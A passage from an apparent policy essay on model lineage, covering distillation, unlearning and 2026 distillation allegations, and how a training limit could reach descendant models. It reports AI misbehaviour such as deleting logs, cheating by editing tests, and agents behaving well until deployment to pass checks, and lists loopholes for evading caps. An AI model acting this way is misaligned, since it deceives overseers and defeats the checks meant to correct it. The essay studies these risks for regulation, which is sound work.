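Later supervised tuning can remove a skill as well as mask it, so C would often repair software less well even when someone asked it to. *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) notes that supervised tuning after reinforcement learning causes substantial losses, which is one reason developers usually do them in the opposite order. The paper's hypothesis is that supervised tuning could overwrite what the model had learned from reward because it changed the weights in every layer much more than reinforcement learning did. The paper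 acknowledges that the result might reverse if reinforcement learning made the larger changes.

*Retaining by Doing* (2025) supports part of this. Across several model families and sizes, supervised tuning damaged performance on tasks outside the training data more than reinforcement learning did. A smaller learning rate reduced the damage, but the model also learned less of the target task. A developer who only wants C to be more polite could probably accept that weaker learning, and would lose less of A.

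How much a model forgets also depends on the source of the examples. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) trained one of Alibaba's Qwen models and one of Google's Gemma models on solutions written by a larger Qwen model, and the Gemma model forgot much more. The paper's theory is that supervised tuning reinforces only the strategies that appear in the examples, while reinforcement learning strengthens every working strategy the model already has. This fits the round of tuning described in the *Qwen3 Technical Report*, which included the model's own filtered answers and did little harm to its reasoning.

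We can't tell from a falling score whether tuning has hidden a skill or removed it. To investigate this, researchers in 2026 tuned chat models on other models' answers to general requests, then tested them on subjects the answers hardly touched. Scores mostly held up on short multiple-choice questions, but for some pairs of models they fell sharply on hard mathematics, which needs long reasoning. This happened even when the answers came from a much stronger model, so the drop was not simply the result of copying a weak teacher.

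The researchers then tuned the damaged models on a small number of general chat answers that the same models had written before the damage. This usually restored most of the lost performance quickly. Ordinary chat could hardly have taught the models advanced mathematics, so they must still have had the ability. The researchers tentatively conclude that the models had picked up another model's reasoning style and reasoned poorly in it. Starting a model's answer with a few lines in its old style also helped. Recovery was not always complete. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model recovered only partly when the tuning changed all the weights instead of a small added correction.

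Other damage may be harder to reverse. *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT* (Jin, Luan and colleagues, 2025) tracked models through supervised tuning on reasoning problems. Performance on unfamiliar problems peaked early and then declined, even as the models kept improving on familiar ones. Reinforcement learning afterwards restored the lost performance, but only if it started from a certain range of points in the tuning. Outside that range, the ability may have been degraded or removed, or there may have been too few successes to reward.

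Later tuning could therefore have either hidden C's repair skill or removed it. If C's chat data came from another model, a drop in its repair score would probably be largely masking, which a tester could check by briefly tuning C on A's old chat answers. Long tuning at a high learning rate could do more lasting damage. None of these studies ran the retraining test on an agent that had learned from outcome reward over hundreds of steps, so the evidence for C comes only from single-answer mathematics, artificial locks and tiny models.

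### Fresh weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, show most clearly that two models can behave alike and still differ in what they could easily relearn. They trained a small language model on equal amounts of English and Korean, and wanted to make it forget Korean. They trained another model, which they call the oracle, on the English alone.

Researchers trained a bilingual model to imitate an oracle, a model that had never learned Korean, until their output probabilities on both languages were almost the same. They trained a second student, which started from random weights, to match the oracle equally well. All three models then behaved almost identically, and all were bad at Korean. When the researchers trained each of them on Korean text, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the other two learned it, and those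 two learned at about the same speed. For a fair comparison, the researchers retrained each model at several learning rates and counted its fastest recovery. The results were similar when the skill to forget was multiplication and division.

By the test above, the first student's Korean was masked. The second student never learned Korean, because it trained only on the oracle's outputs.

In practice there is no oracle to copy, so Lee and colleagues used ordinary methods to suppress the skill in the original model, then trained a fresh student on the suppressed model's outputs. The student was always harder to retrain than the suppressed model, and sometimes nearly as hard as a model that had never seen the skill. The benefit was smaller when the suppression step had gone badly. One method left the arithmetic model with 6.8% accuracy on multiplication and division and only 62% on the addition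 and subtraction it was supposed to keep, while the best method left it with 1.3% and 80%. The student trained from the weaker method's model relearned faster than the one trained from the best method's model.

Training a fresh student is expensive, so they also tried starting from a damaged copy of the suppressed model:

$$\theta_{\text{damaged}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}} + \alpha\beta N$$

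Here $\theta_{\text{suppressed}}$ is the suppressed model's weights, $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the size of the noise and $\alpha$ is the fraction by which the old weights shrink. If $\alpha = 0.6$ and $\beta = 0.1$, each weight shrinks to 40% of its value and gains a little noise. The researchers then trained the damaged copy to imitate the suppressed model. The more they shrank the old weights, the harder the skill was to relearn and the more compute the repair took. An $\alpha$ of 0.2 made a noticeable difference for Korean, while arithmetic needed about 0.55. At its strongest, the method matched training from scratch on perfectly filtered data while using 60% to 80% as much compute.

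The results were less impressive on a real pretrained model, Google's Gemma-2-2B, with questions about biological and cyber weapons. The method still slowed relearning, but the model's score on a general exam fell by almost 5%, and some other methods offered a similar trade-off. Lee and colleagues suspect that they did too little distillation. All these experiments concern knowledge and skills from pretraining, so applying the results to a disposition learned from reward is an extrapolation.

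If it does, C differs from B in keeping whatever its tuning failed to overwrite in A's weights, including things that no conversation reveals. A later test should therefore be able to find signs of A in C's weights. Someone who downloads C and tunes it on a few software repairs could also accidentally recover much of A. Jain and colleagues warn of a similar accident, in which tuning on a superficially unrelated task removes a model's safety training.

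B learns from A only through A's outputs, so what it learns depends heavily on which outputs its developer uses. A model trained from random weights on C's small talk would probably acquire neither the repair skill nor a habit of deleting logs. But a developer who wants a repair agent has to train it on repairs, and in Anthropic's models the misbehaviour persisted in agentic work. Few developers would start from random weights, and starting from A's own base model would make subliminal learning possible.

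## Which earlier models count as a model's ancestors

Model A is an ancestor of both B and C, although B was trained only on A's text and C started from A's weights. Real models usually have more than one ancestor. A developer might start from one company's weights, train on the outputs of another company's model and use a third model to grade the answers.

We can record this history as a graph. Each point is one version of a model or one dataset, and an arrow runs from X to Y if X directly shaped Y. A model's lineage is every point from which you can reach the model by following arrows. Training a model on its own answers creates a new version, with an arrow from the old one, so following arrows never leads back to the same point.

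The points have to be versions because products with similar names can be related in unexpected ways. According to NVIDIA, which hosts Kimi K2.5, the Chinese company Moonshot AI made this open model by continuing the pretraining of Kimi-K2-Base on about 15 trillion more tokens. Moonshot had also made the finished Kimi K2 from that base, partly by reinforcement learning. In terms of weights, K2 is therefore K2.5's sibling, although the names suggest it is an ancestor, and K2's reinforcement learning didn't reach K2.5 that way. If Moonshot also trained K2.5 on K2's outputs, that would be a separate arrow from K2 to K2.5.

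### A graph of five models

A started from a pretrained model, P, and B starts from an unrelated pretrained model, Q. A writes many successful repairs, which go into a dataset, T. Some of the repairs are confusing, so the developer has C read them all and delete the worst. B then trains on the rest.

| From | To | What passes along the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| P | A | Weights |
| A | C | Weights |
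| Q | B | Weights |
| A | T | The text of A's repairs |
| C | T | C's choice of which repairs to delete |
| T | B | The repairs that remain |

A, C, P and Q are all ancestors of B. A is an ancestor both because it wrote the repairs and because C, which has A's weights, chose among them. P is an ancestor of A, and so of B by both routes. C's only ancestors are A and P. If B's developer bought T from a data seller, the developer might know about only one of B's ancestors, Q.

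If human programmers had written the repairs instead, A would still be an ancestor of B, because C would still have chosen which repairs to keep, but A's influence would be far weaker. A list of ancestors is therefore not very informative unless it also gives the type and approximate strength of each link.

### What each kind of link can carry

A model that starts from an earlier model's weights can inherit anything that model had, including habits nobody has noticed. Copying the weights copies the whole model, so what the new model keeps depends on how much later training overwrites. Developers also sometimes average the weights of two models, so the new model inherits from both parents.

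Training on a model's outputs can pass on skills and some dispositions, but only those that affect the chosen outputs. The number of examples is a poor guide to how much the student learns. Kopiczko and colleagues improved their student models' work with everyday apps using 270 trajectories, and Dang and colleagues passed on the deletion habit with at most 400 short plans. A few hundred examples can be enough if they all concern one behaviour, or if the student can nearly do the task already.

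A teacher model's output probabilities contain more information than the text it generates. If a teacher would archive a suspicious file 70% of the time and delete it 30% of the time, a single output will probably show it archiving the file, but the probabilities show how likely it is to do either.

When another model grades the student's answers, the link carries the grader's judgements, without examples of how to act. The amount of information is small. A pass-or-fail grade contains at most one bit, and a score from 1 to 10 contains at most

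$$\log_2 10 \approx 3.3 \text{ bits}$$

So 150,000 such scores contain at most about 500,000 bits, or 62 kilobytes, about the size of a 10,000-word essay. But A learned its 200-step repairs from one bit per attempt, so a grader can have a large effect while sending little information. Its grades determine which of the student's own discoveries training reinforces. If it gives confident answers higher grades, the student will become more confident without seeing any of the grader's writing. I expect this link to matter when the grades make up much of the reward over a long training run.

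Thinking Machines, an American AI company, used two automated graders to train its open model Inkling, which it released in July 2026. One grader scored each answer against a checklist. Because models can exploit a checklist by scattering plausible facts that might match an item, the other grader searched the web to verify each factual claim. The company's announcement doesn't identify the models behind the graders, so an outsider can't tell which models to add to Inkling's ancestry.

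A model can also influence another by filtering its data. Suppose a share $q$ of the examples show some trait and the filter keeps a share $k$ of all the examples. At most, the filter keeps every example with the trait, so the trait's share afterwards satisfies

$$q' \le \frac{q}{k}$$

If 200 of 10,000 repairs involve cheating and the filter keeps 9,000, at most 2.2% of the remaining repairs involve cheating. If it keeps 1,000, the share could reach 20%. A filter that removes few examples can therefore change the mix only slightly, and no filter can add a trait that none of the examples show.

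Prompts written by another model have no such limit, because they determine what the student practises. If a student is trained with outcome reward on tasks whose tests it can edit, it has many chances to discover that editing them earns reward, even if the model that wrote the tasks never cheated.

The weakest link between a model and an earlier one is usually stray AI text in web data. DeepSeek acknowledged in its R1 paper that some web pages in the pretraining data contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. If 1% of the 45 trillion tokens used to pretrain Inkling came from chatbots, those 450 billion tokens would be about 100 times as much text as the 800,000 samples DeepSeek used to train its student models. But that text would come from many different models and be mixed into 99 times as much other text, and nobody would have selected it for successful answers. It could easily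 teach a model to call itself ChatGPT, but it is much less likely to teach it how to carry out a 200-step repair, although this could change as people publish more records of agents at work.

On this definition, almost every recent language model has some version of ChatGPT among its ancestors, as well as models that nobody could name.

The best way to measure any of these links is to retrain the model without it and compare the results. Konig and colleagues could do this because their models were small. A company is unlikely to retrain a model with hundreds of billions of parameters to find out what one dataset contributed, so for large models we usually have to judge from the kind of link and its approximate size.

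### Specialists merged into one model

Some of the strongest open models were trained on data from several teacher models that the same company had trained with reinforcement learning. According to DeepSeek's December 2025 report on DeepSeek-V3.2, the company started from one pretrained model and used large-scale reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in fields such as mathematics, programming and agentic search. The specialists then generated training data for a single general model. This model scored slightly below the specialists in their own fields, and another round of reinforcement learning closed the gap.

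Xiaomi merges specialist models into MiMo-V2-Flash by on-policy distillation, using the specialist for the relevant field as the teacher. It can combine the teacher's scores with a reward for the final result. DeepSeek also merges specialists this way for its later V4 models, replacing the final mixed round of reinforcement learning it used for V3.2.

Developers have practical reasons to train specialist models separately and then merge them. Training one model on everything at once can make it better at one subject and worse at another, and separate teams can work on separate specialists. Developers may therefore work this way without intending to hide anything. But someone who read only the record of V4's merger would see a student matching its teachers' probabilities, because the outcome rewards would appear only in the specialists' records.

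The specialists share a pretrained ancestor with the general model, which is the condition under which subliminal learning occurs. The company may also never release the specialists, in which case outsiders could not compare the general model's behaviour with that of its teachers.

### Inkling and Kimi K2.5

A model can also be openly linked to another company's models. Thinking Machines describes Inkling as trained from scratch, which is accurate for its weights. After pretraining, the company first tuned Inkling on synthetic data from open models, including Kimi K2.5, and then used reinforcement learning on more than 30 million attempts.

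*Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes how Moonshot trained its model with reinforcement learning on text and images together. Kimi K2.5 inherited weights from Kimi-K2-Base, and Inkling was trained on Kimi K2.5's outputs. Both models are therefore part of Inkling's lineage, which included a model trained with reinforcement learning before Inkling received any reward itself.

Thinking Machines says that most of the computing went to reinforcement learning and only a small fraction to this first tuning, but that doesn't show how much Inkling got from Kimi. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce what a model sometimes does, so a small amount of imitation at the start could determine which solutions it finds. But 30 million attempts could also replace many early habits. During reinforcement learning, Inkling's reasoning became terser without any reward aimed at its style, so at least one feature of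 the early model changed a great deal.

Inkling is a simple case for a training limit because its own record includes reinforcement learning. A company that did only the initial tuning would be a harder case.

### The allegations of 2026

The teacher's owner had forbidden the largest alleged transfers between companies. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and another Chinese company, MiniMax, of training on the outputs of its Claude models. Anthropic counted more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and said the companies had also broken its terms of service.

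In September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) described further campaigns by seven companies. Anthropic gave no total, but its figures for individual companies add up to about 190 million exchanges. Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, accounts for almost 80% of them.

| Company | February report | September report | Period of the September count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | – | over 151 million | May to July |
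| Moonshot | over 3.4 million | over 23 million | May to July |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | over 12.1 million | 14 days in July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | over 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July |
| Xiaomi | – | over 400,000 | 20 days in March and April |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | no count | – |
| SenseTime | – | no count | – |

The periods in the table differ too much to show which companies used Claude most heavily. A single training example can also contain many exchanges. In the experiments by Kopiczko and colleagues, one app task took GPT-5.6 Luna about 17 turns. If each turn counts as an exchange, 150,000 exchanges would make fewer than 9,000 trajectories of that length.

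Many exchanges also served purposes other than copying. In February, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek had used Claude as a reward model for reinforcement learning, grading answers against a set of criteria. According to the September account, Zhipu used Claude to filter training data and write tasks, and most of the exchanges counted over one ten-day period were for cleaning up text already collected. The same account reports that Alibaba used Claude to help build environments for reinforcement learning. Two companies' models could therefore be linked in several ways.

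The people training a student model might not know about some of its ancestors. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. It also says Moonshot silently passed some customers' requests to Claude and returned Claude's answers under the Kimi name, including almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. If that is right, a customer who trained a model on those answers would have recorded Kimi as the teacher rather than Claude.

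#### How Anthropic identified the companies

To identify who ran the February campaigns, Anthropic used IP addresses, request metadata, shared infrastructure and, in some cases, other companies' reports of the same activity. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to specific researchers and matched Moonshot's to the public profiles of senior staff. In MiniMax's case, the timing of the activity matched the company's public product plans. When Anthropic released a new model, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

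These are reasonable ways to find out who sent the requests, but they are weaker evidence of what the senders did with the answers, since companies also use rivals' models to compare them with their own or to write ordinary code. Huge numbers of repetitive prompts make training more likely. For Alibaba, Anthropic goes further and says that the transcripts became supervised training data for Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. Outsiders can't check this, because Anthropic has published its conclusions and some examples but not the logs.

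Anthropic competes with all the companies it accuses. It also supports restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and cites the February findings as a reason for them. Anthropic benefits if readers believe that its rivals' progress depends on Claude, though this doesn't make the accusations false.

#### The American government's account

The US government made a broader accusation in September 2026. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI (2026) said that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024. The agencies said the Chinese government probably knew about this, and they called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

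The agencies also said that Moonshot used data from GPT-4o to train Kimi K2 and data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. If the claim about K2 is true, GPT-4o might be an ancestor of Inkling, depending on when Moonshot used the data. If Moonshot used it to pretrain Kimi-K2-Base, GPT-4o is an ancestor of Kimi K2.5 and, through it, of Inkling. If Moonshot used it only in K2's later training, this chain ends at K2, unless K2's own outputs were used to train K2.5. The agencies mention supervised tuning and reinforcement learning, which suggests later training, but they don't explicitly say which stage used the data.

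The agencies name twelve American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. They include GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released that September. Neither can be an ancestor of the original R1, which DeepSeek released in January 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, but a lineage has to distinguish between versions.

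Fable 5's role is also unclear. Anthropic says one illicit distillation case involved its Fable or Mythos-class models. It says Zhipu gave up an attempt to distill Fable's cyber skills, and its account of Moonshot mentions Opus but not Fable. The agencies may have had other information. They may also have relied partly on the American companies' own reports, in which case their advisory isn't a fully independent check on Anthropic.

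China has denied the accusations.

#### How much did it contribute?

It is easier to show that a company copied some outputs than to show that those outputs had much effect on its models. Nathan Lambert, an American researcher who builds open models, argued after the February report that 150,000 exchanges could have made little difference to DeepSeek's next large model, though the totals for Moonshot and MiniMax might matter more. Anthropic's count for DeepSeek has since grown about 80-fold, which weakens his doubt about DeepSeek.

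A better reason for doubt is that the companies have other sources of skill. DeepSeek's work on R1 had already shown how much reinforcement learning can add without a teacher, and DeepSeek also makes its own teachers through the specialist pipelines. Distillation could still have saved these companies time, especially on agentic work, where successful trajectories are hard to produce. Anthropic says its research found large gains from fewer exchanges than the companies collected, but it gives no figures.

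The public evidence therefore doesn't seem to justify the word "core" in the government's advisory. Testing that claim would require one of the accused companies to retrain one of its models without the American outputs. At least for Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot, there is better evidence that a link exists than of how large it is.

### What outsiders can learn about GPT-6.1 Sol

A model's parents can be hard to identify even when nobody alleges wrongdoing. OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Sol, a mid-range model, a day after abandoning GPT-6.1 Astra, which had often ignored instructions in testing, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol, a cheaper AI model with near-flagship performance*. The public knows Sol's price, test scores and some of its failure rates, but these don't show how OpenAI trained it.

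Digital Trends' *OpenAI’s new GPT-6.1 Sol gets surprisingly close to Astra* calls GPT-6.1 Sol an upgraded version of GPT-6 Sol. That is a reporter's description of a product, and a company can upgrade a product by replacing its model completely. The shared "6.1" doesn't establish a link to the abandoned model either. GPT-6.1 Sol matches GPT-6 Astra on a coding test called DeepSWE, but two models can score alike without one being distilled from the other.

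We know more about GPT-6 Astra, the flagship OpenAI released in early September, because European rules require a summary of its training content. The template for that summary covers synthetic data as well as other sources, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI says that Astra is not a modification or fine-tune of a prior model, and that the company generated synthetic training data with its own models, "including GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4".

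An outsider can therefore link those models to Astra and trace one of them a step further back. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) states that GPT-5.5 was not a modification of an earlier model either. But "GPT-5.6" covers more than one model, including Luna and Sol, and OpenAI doesn't say which it used. OpenAI also mentions unnamed internal and third-party models that generated data for reasoning and coding, and says that its measures against illegal content may include model-based classifiers. It doesn't quantify any of these links.

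Many models have no such summary. AIAL, a research group in Dublin, noted in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* that OpenAI had published one for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI says that its data disclosures for Astra also apply to "all subsequent releases in the model lifecycle", but doesn't list those releases. Unless OpenAI says that GPT-6.1 Sol is one of them, outsiders can't use Astra's summary to identify GPT-6.1 Sol's parents.

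## Whether a training limit must cover the whole lineage

If outsiders often can't name a model's ancestors, a training limit that depends on ancestry will be hard to apply. It would be simpler to check only a model's latest training. The argument for looking further back has three premises:

1. The limit exists because of what long-horizon outcome reward does to a model.
2. Those effects can pass to a student through imitation, or survive later tuning.
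3. Regulators can't rely on tests of the finished model to find them.

If all three are true, a limit that ignores ancestors will miss some of the models it was meant to stop.

### Is the danger in the model or in its training?

Someone could reject the first premise by arguing that the danger comes from the training itself. While A learns, it takes millions of actions, and it might escape or do damage before its training ends. The limit would then resemble a rule against a risky laboratory experiment, and the product would need no special treatment. B makes no attempts during its training, so there would be no reason to cover it.

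The main advocates give a different reason. In his interview with the Center for AI Policy, Cohen said the key is to avoid building systems that could escape human control and that nobody can validly test for safety. That is a worry about finished systems, and B could be one. A legislature that cared only about accidents during training could ignore B and C, but it should say so in the law, because the purpose of the limit determines how far back in a model's lineage it needs to reach.

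### Do the effects really pass on?

The second premise is easiest to defend for C, which has A's weights. For B, the evidence of transfer from A is good for skills, fair for everyday habits and missing for long-range goals. If only skills transfer, B may just be good at programming, and extending the limit to B would take a useful tool away from people without any benefit.

But Cohen's proposal sets its limit by what a system can do, because nobody knows how to establish what a very capable planner will pursue. If B has acquired enough of A's skill to thwart human control, a regulator would want evidence that B's goals are harmless, which the experiments don't provide either. For B, then, the premise is partly a precaution, and its value depends on the harm it might prevent. A 1% chance that B inherits a bad goal hardly matters if B can only repair small software projects, but it matters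 a great deal if B could take over a power grid. This is a reason to apply lineage rules only above some level of capability.

### Could testing do the job instead?

Testing finished models has revealed a lot. Agentic tests exposed misbehaviour in Anthropic's models that chat tests had missed, and a single good demonstration often restored skills that researchers had hidden behind a password. Cohen's argument against testing applies to agents that can recognise a test and have a reason to pass it, and B may be far from being such an agent.

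However, the testers in these studies knew what they were looking for. Knowing a model's lineage makes testing better because it helps inspectors choose what to test. A 200-step software repair is the obvious thing to try for an inspector who knows that C descends from A, but she would have no particular reason to try it if she knew only that C is a polite chatbot.

This reply supports only the weaker conclusion that developers should have to disclose a model's ancestors, so that inspectors can choose the right tests. The original conclusion, that a ban on A's training must extend to A's descendants, follows only if models are capable enough to fool an inspector who knows what to look for.

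### If nobody trains A, who teaches B?

The premises also don't fully support the conclusion. If the limit works, A never exists, so B has no teacher and covering ancestors separately would be pointless.

The limit won't work that well, because somebody may have trained A before it began, under a research exemption, or in a country without a limit. Cohen suggested that the United States could deal with other countries by restricting their access to computing resources or by signing treaties. Neither would stop a file of A's repairs from crossing a border. At about four bytes per token, 10,000 trajectories of 50,000 tokens each would take up about 2 gigabytes, which fits on a cheap memory stick.

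Applying a training limit to a model's whole lineage is mainly useful when the teacher model was trained outside the limit's jurisdiction. It also helps within the jurisdiction, because training a teacher illegally is less profitable if nobody may sell the models descended from it.

### Four rules and five models

A legislature could write the limit in at least four ways:

- A last-stage rule covers a model if its most recent stage of training used long-horizon outcome reward.
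- A weights rule covers it if any update to its weights used such a reward, including updates to the weights it started from.
- An outputs rule adds models that learned from the outputs of a covered model.
- A behaviour rule ignores history and restricts what the finished system may do.

Two more models, W and H, help show the differences. W's developer pretrained it on web text, about 1% of which came from chatbots, and then tuned it on conversations written by people. H learned from human programmers how to repair software. Its developer then had A grade each of H's actions individually and trained H to prefer actions with high grades.

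| Model | Last-stage rule | Weights rule | Outputs rule | Behaviour rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (long-horizon outcome reward) | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered when it acts alone for long |
| B (copied A's repairs) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered | Covered when it acts alone for long |
| C (A after chat tuning) | Not covered | Covered | Covered | Covered only if someone runs it as an agent |
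| W (some AI text in its web data) | Not covered | Not covered | Covered if any trace counts | Covered only if someone runs it as an agent |
| H (human repairs, graded by A) | Not covered | Not covered | Depends on whether a grade is an output | Covered when it acts alone for long |

A rule that applies only to the last stage of training is close to useless, because a developer could escape it by spending an afternoon tuning the model on cooking recipes. It would also treat two models differently if their developers had run the same stages in a different order.

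The weights rule is much better and probably the easiest of the historical rules to apply, because a developer normally knows which file it loaded the weights from. The rule covers C however long the chat tuning lasted. That is too strict if the tuning removed what A had learned, but a developer could be allowed to prove this with a retraining test like the one described for C.

The weights rule does not cover B, so it would push developers who now tune other people's models towards copying those models' outputs instead. A drafter could also count any selection of data by final result as outcome reward. That would be sensible in any case, since a model that trains repeatedly on its own successful attempts is effectively doing reinforcement learning. It would also cover B as described so far, because B's developer kept only the repairs that passed. But the developer could stop filtering, as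 Kopiczko and colleagues did with their app trajectories, and B would probably still learn a lot.

Of the three rules based on history, only the outputs rule reliably catches B. It applies less clearly to H, which has none of A's weights and never saw a repair that A wrote. H is rewarded with A's grades of single actions, so its own reward has a horizon of one step. But those grades reflect what A learned from outcomes 200 steps away, so they might bring back the cheating that Farquhar and colleagues saw with outcome-based scores. A drafter who wants to cover H should mention grades explicitly, since a court could easily read "outputs" to mean text.

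### Capping autonomous actions

In *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (2025), Takayuki Osogami, a researcher at IBM, argues for the behaviour rule. He wants to limit how many actions agents take in a row without a human, "regardless of how they are developed". He would keep training compute as part of a wider system of regulation, but he thinks it is not informative enough about agents that do much of their reasoning after training.

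Regulators would raise the cap gradually, accepting sequences of $T$ actions once there is enough evidence that all sequences of $T-1$ actions carry very low risk. An agent that hasn't finished after $T$ actions would have to consult a person. Developers would tell the regulator which actions the agent may take, how they count those actions and what evidence they have that shorter sequences are safe. Osogami suggests they could count only actions that affect the outside world, such as commands to other software, and leave out individual tokens of reasoning.

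This rule treats A and B alike, and nobody has to know where B came from. It also handles C sensibly, because C can chat freely and comes under the cap only when someone asks it to act. These are big advantages for anyone who doubts that lineage can be traced.

The weakest part is the step from $T-1$ to $T$. Suppose an agent has made $n$ attempts of a given length and none has gone badly. If the attempts are independent and representative, we can be 95% confident that the true rate of bad attempts is below about

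$$\frac{3}{n}$$

Bringing that below one in a million takes 3 million clean attempts at each new length. The attempts also may not be representative. Osogami notes that an agent could behave well until a date by which it expects its developer to have deployed it. Clean records of 199 steps would be no evidence of how such an agent would behave at step 200.

Developers could also pack more into each action. Osogami describes an agent that searches for a good sequence of reasoning steps and then retrains its language model to produce the whole sequence in one step. This also uses imitation to get around a limit, with the agent as its own teacher. Actions that affect the world could be combined in a similar way. An agent that has learned to write one script containing fifty commands might use one action instead of fifty, depending on how its developer counts actions.

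Several agents can also divide a long job between them. Osogami would count the actions of cooperating agents together, but he has no solution for agents that cooperate by chance. He also concedes that malicious developers could find technical loopholes, and relies on legal penalties to deter them.

More fundamentally, A still exists under the cap, and anyone who steals or downloads its weights can run it without one. The cap would also stop a model that learned only from human programmers after the same number of actions as A, even though Cohen and Hutter's argument for the safety of human imitation applies to that model and not to A. Osogami accepts that his rule would slow the growth of autonomy and says this is intentional. The cap makes more sense as an addition to a training limit than as a replacement.

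### When almost everything is a descendant

Read literally, the outputs rule covers W and nearly every other language model trained on recent web pages, so a ban based on it would prohibit nearly all new language models. If the rule only required a label, nearly all of them would carry the same one, and the label would be uninformative.

Perversely, a developer that had carefully avoided A's outputs would get no credit for it, because its model would be covered anyway.

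Cohen thinks we can't wait until someone can draw a tight boundary. His exemption for systems that are "basically like pure human imitations" would reduce the damage from a boundary that is too broad, but hardly any new model would qualify if being trained on a single page written by a chatbot were enough to lose the exemption.

The exemption would also have to end if the model's training changed. Cohen thinks a very good imitator of people might need more cognitive capacity than people have, and that retraining it towards another objective could unlock some of that capacity. An exempt model would therefore be a promising starting point for a new A.

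So the outputs rule needs a cut-off, and drafters have several candidates.

#### Share of the training data

The most obvious cut-off would count a model as a descendant of model A only if A's outputs made up more than some percentage of its training data, such as 1%.

This gets the cases that matter backwards. The samples that DeepSeek used to train its students came to about 4.3 billion tokens. The Qwen2.5 models behind several of those students had already seen about 18 trillion tokens in pretraining. The teacher's share was therefore

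$$\frac{4.3 \times 10^9}{1.8 \times 10^{13}} \approx 0.024\%$$

On this measure, these students would be exempt by a wide margin, while W would sit right on the line.

Regulators could instead measure the share within each stage of training. DeepSeek's students would then be near 100%. But a developer could lower the share by adding harmless chat to the stage, which costs little and, as far as anyone knows, wouldn't stop the student from learning repairs. A limit on the absolute number of long trajectories would be harder to get around this way, but it would have to be low, given what Kopiczko and colleagues achieved with 270.

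#### Capability gained

A cut-off based on what the student gained is closer to the purpose of the limit. It would clearly cover the small student that learned app tasks from GPT-5.6 Luna. For a student like B, the developer can measure the gain easily by testing Q before the tuning and B after it.

It is less practical for W, whose developer would have to repeat the pretraining without the chatbot pages to find out what they contributed. The regulator would also have to measure the gain from a fixed starting point. Otherwise, if gains of less than five points were exempt, a developer could stay exempt by training in ten rounds that each added four points.

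A capability test also doesn't show whether B has picked up a habit of deleting logs. A student could inherit a harmful habit like this from its teacher without gaining any measurable skill.

#### Number of generations

A law could cover A's students but not those models' students. The effects may fade with each generation. If every generation passed on the highest fractions that Konig and colleagues measured, about 61% for Qwen and 32% for Llama, the third generation of students would retain about 23% and 3% of the original effect, respectively.

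But nobody has shown that the fraction stays the same, and repeated filtering for success can make cheating more common with every generation.

This cut-off is also the easiest to get around. A developer can train a throwaway model on A's repairs, have it write new repairs, and train B on those, so that B is two generations removed from A and therefore exempt.

#### Date

Exempting everything before a certain date would be easy to administer, and fair to developers who couldn't have known a rule was coming. The drafters' important decision is which date to choose.

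If the limit exempts outputs from any teacher trained before it, every existing open model can keep producing exempt trajectories forever. If it exempts text that existed before the limit, the supply is finite and W's older web pages are no longer a problem. But that exemption would include every collection of successful repairs already online, and people would have a reason to backdate new ones. The safest choice is to exempt only students trained before the limit, though W's successors would still be covered.

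#### Knowledge

Finally, the rule could apply only to developers who knew, or should have known, that their data came from a covered model. This would protect a start-up that downloads a free collection of repairs in good faith.

A rule that exempts developers who don't know where their data came from rewards them for not asking. If companies buy their data from sellers, as Anthropic says SenseTime did, covered data would become exempt after passing through a chain of sellers who each ask no questions. A duty to make reasonable enquiries about the data's source would help.

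A model is just as dangerous if its developer didn't know what it was learning from, so the developer's knowledge seems a poor basis for deciding which models a training limit should cover. It does seem a good basis for deciding whom to punish.

#### A narrower outputs rule

Of these, the kind of data seems a better guide than its quantity. A workable rule might cover a model in any of the following cases:

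- Its own training used long-horizon outcome reward, or repeatedly selected its attempts by their final result.
- It started from the weights of a covered model.
- Its developer trained it on a collection of multi-step trajectories that a covered model wrote, or used a covered model's grades as a main source of reward.

The definition refers to covered models, so it applies to every generation, and putting a throwaway model in the middle of the lineage doesn't avoid the limit. B, C and H are covered. W is exempt because nobody chose its chatbot pages as records of an agent at work.

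Such a limit would still be broad and might cover most new coding agents, because many developers train them on trajectories from models that learned through reinforcement learning. Whether that is acceptable depends on what the limit requires. Developers could manage a duty to name a model's ancestors and test for their known faults, even if it applied to thousands of models, but a prohibition would be too great a burden unless it applied only above a high threshold of capability.

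### How existing laws treat derived models

As far as news coverage shows, no law in force restricts long-horizon outcome reward. But legislators have already had to decide when one model counts as a version of another, and they have found later training of the same weights much easier to deal with than distillation.

#### New York

New York's legislature tried to cover distillation directly in 2025. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), known as the RAISE Act, defined a "frontier model" as one that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations and over $100 million of computing to train. The definition also included any model distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the new model cost more than $5 million.

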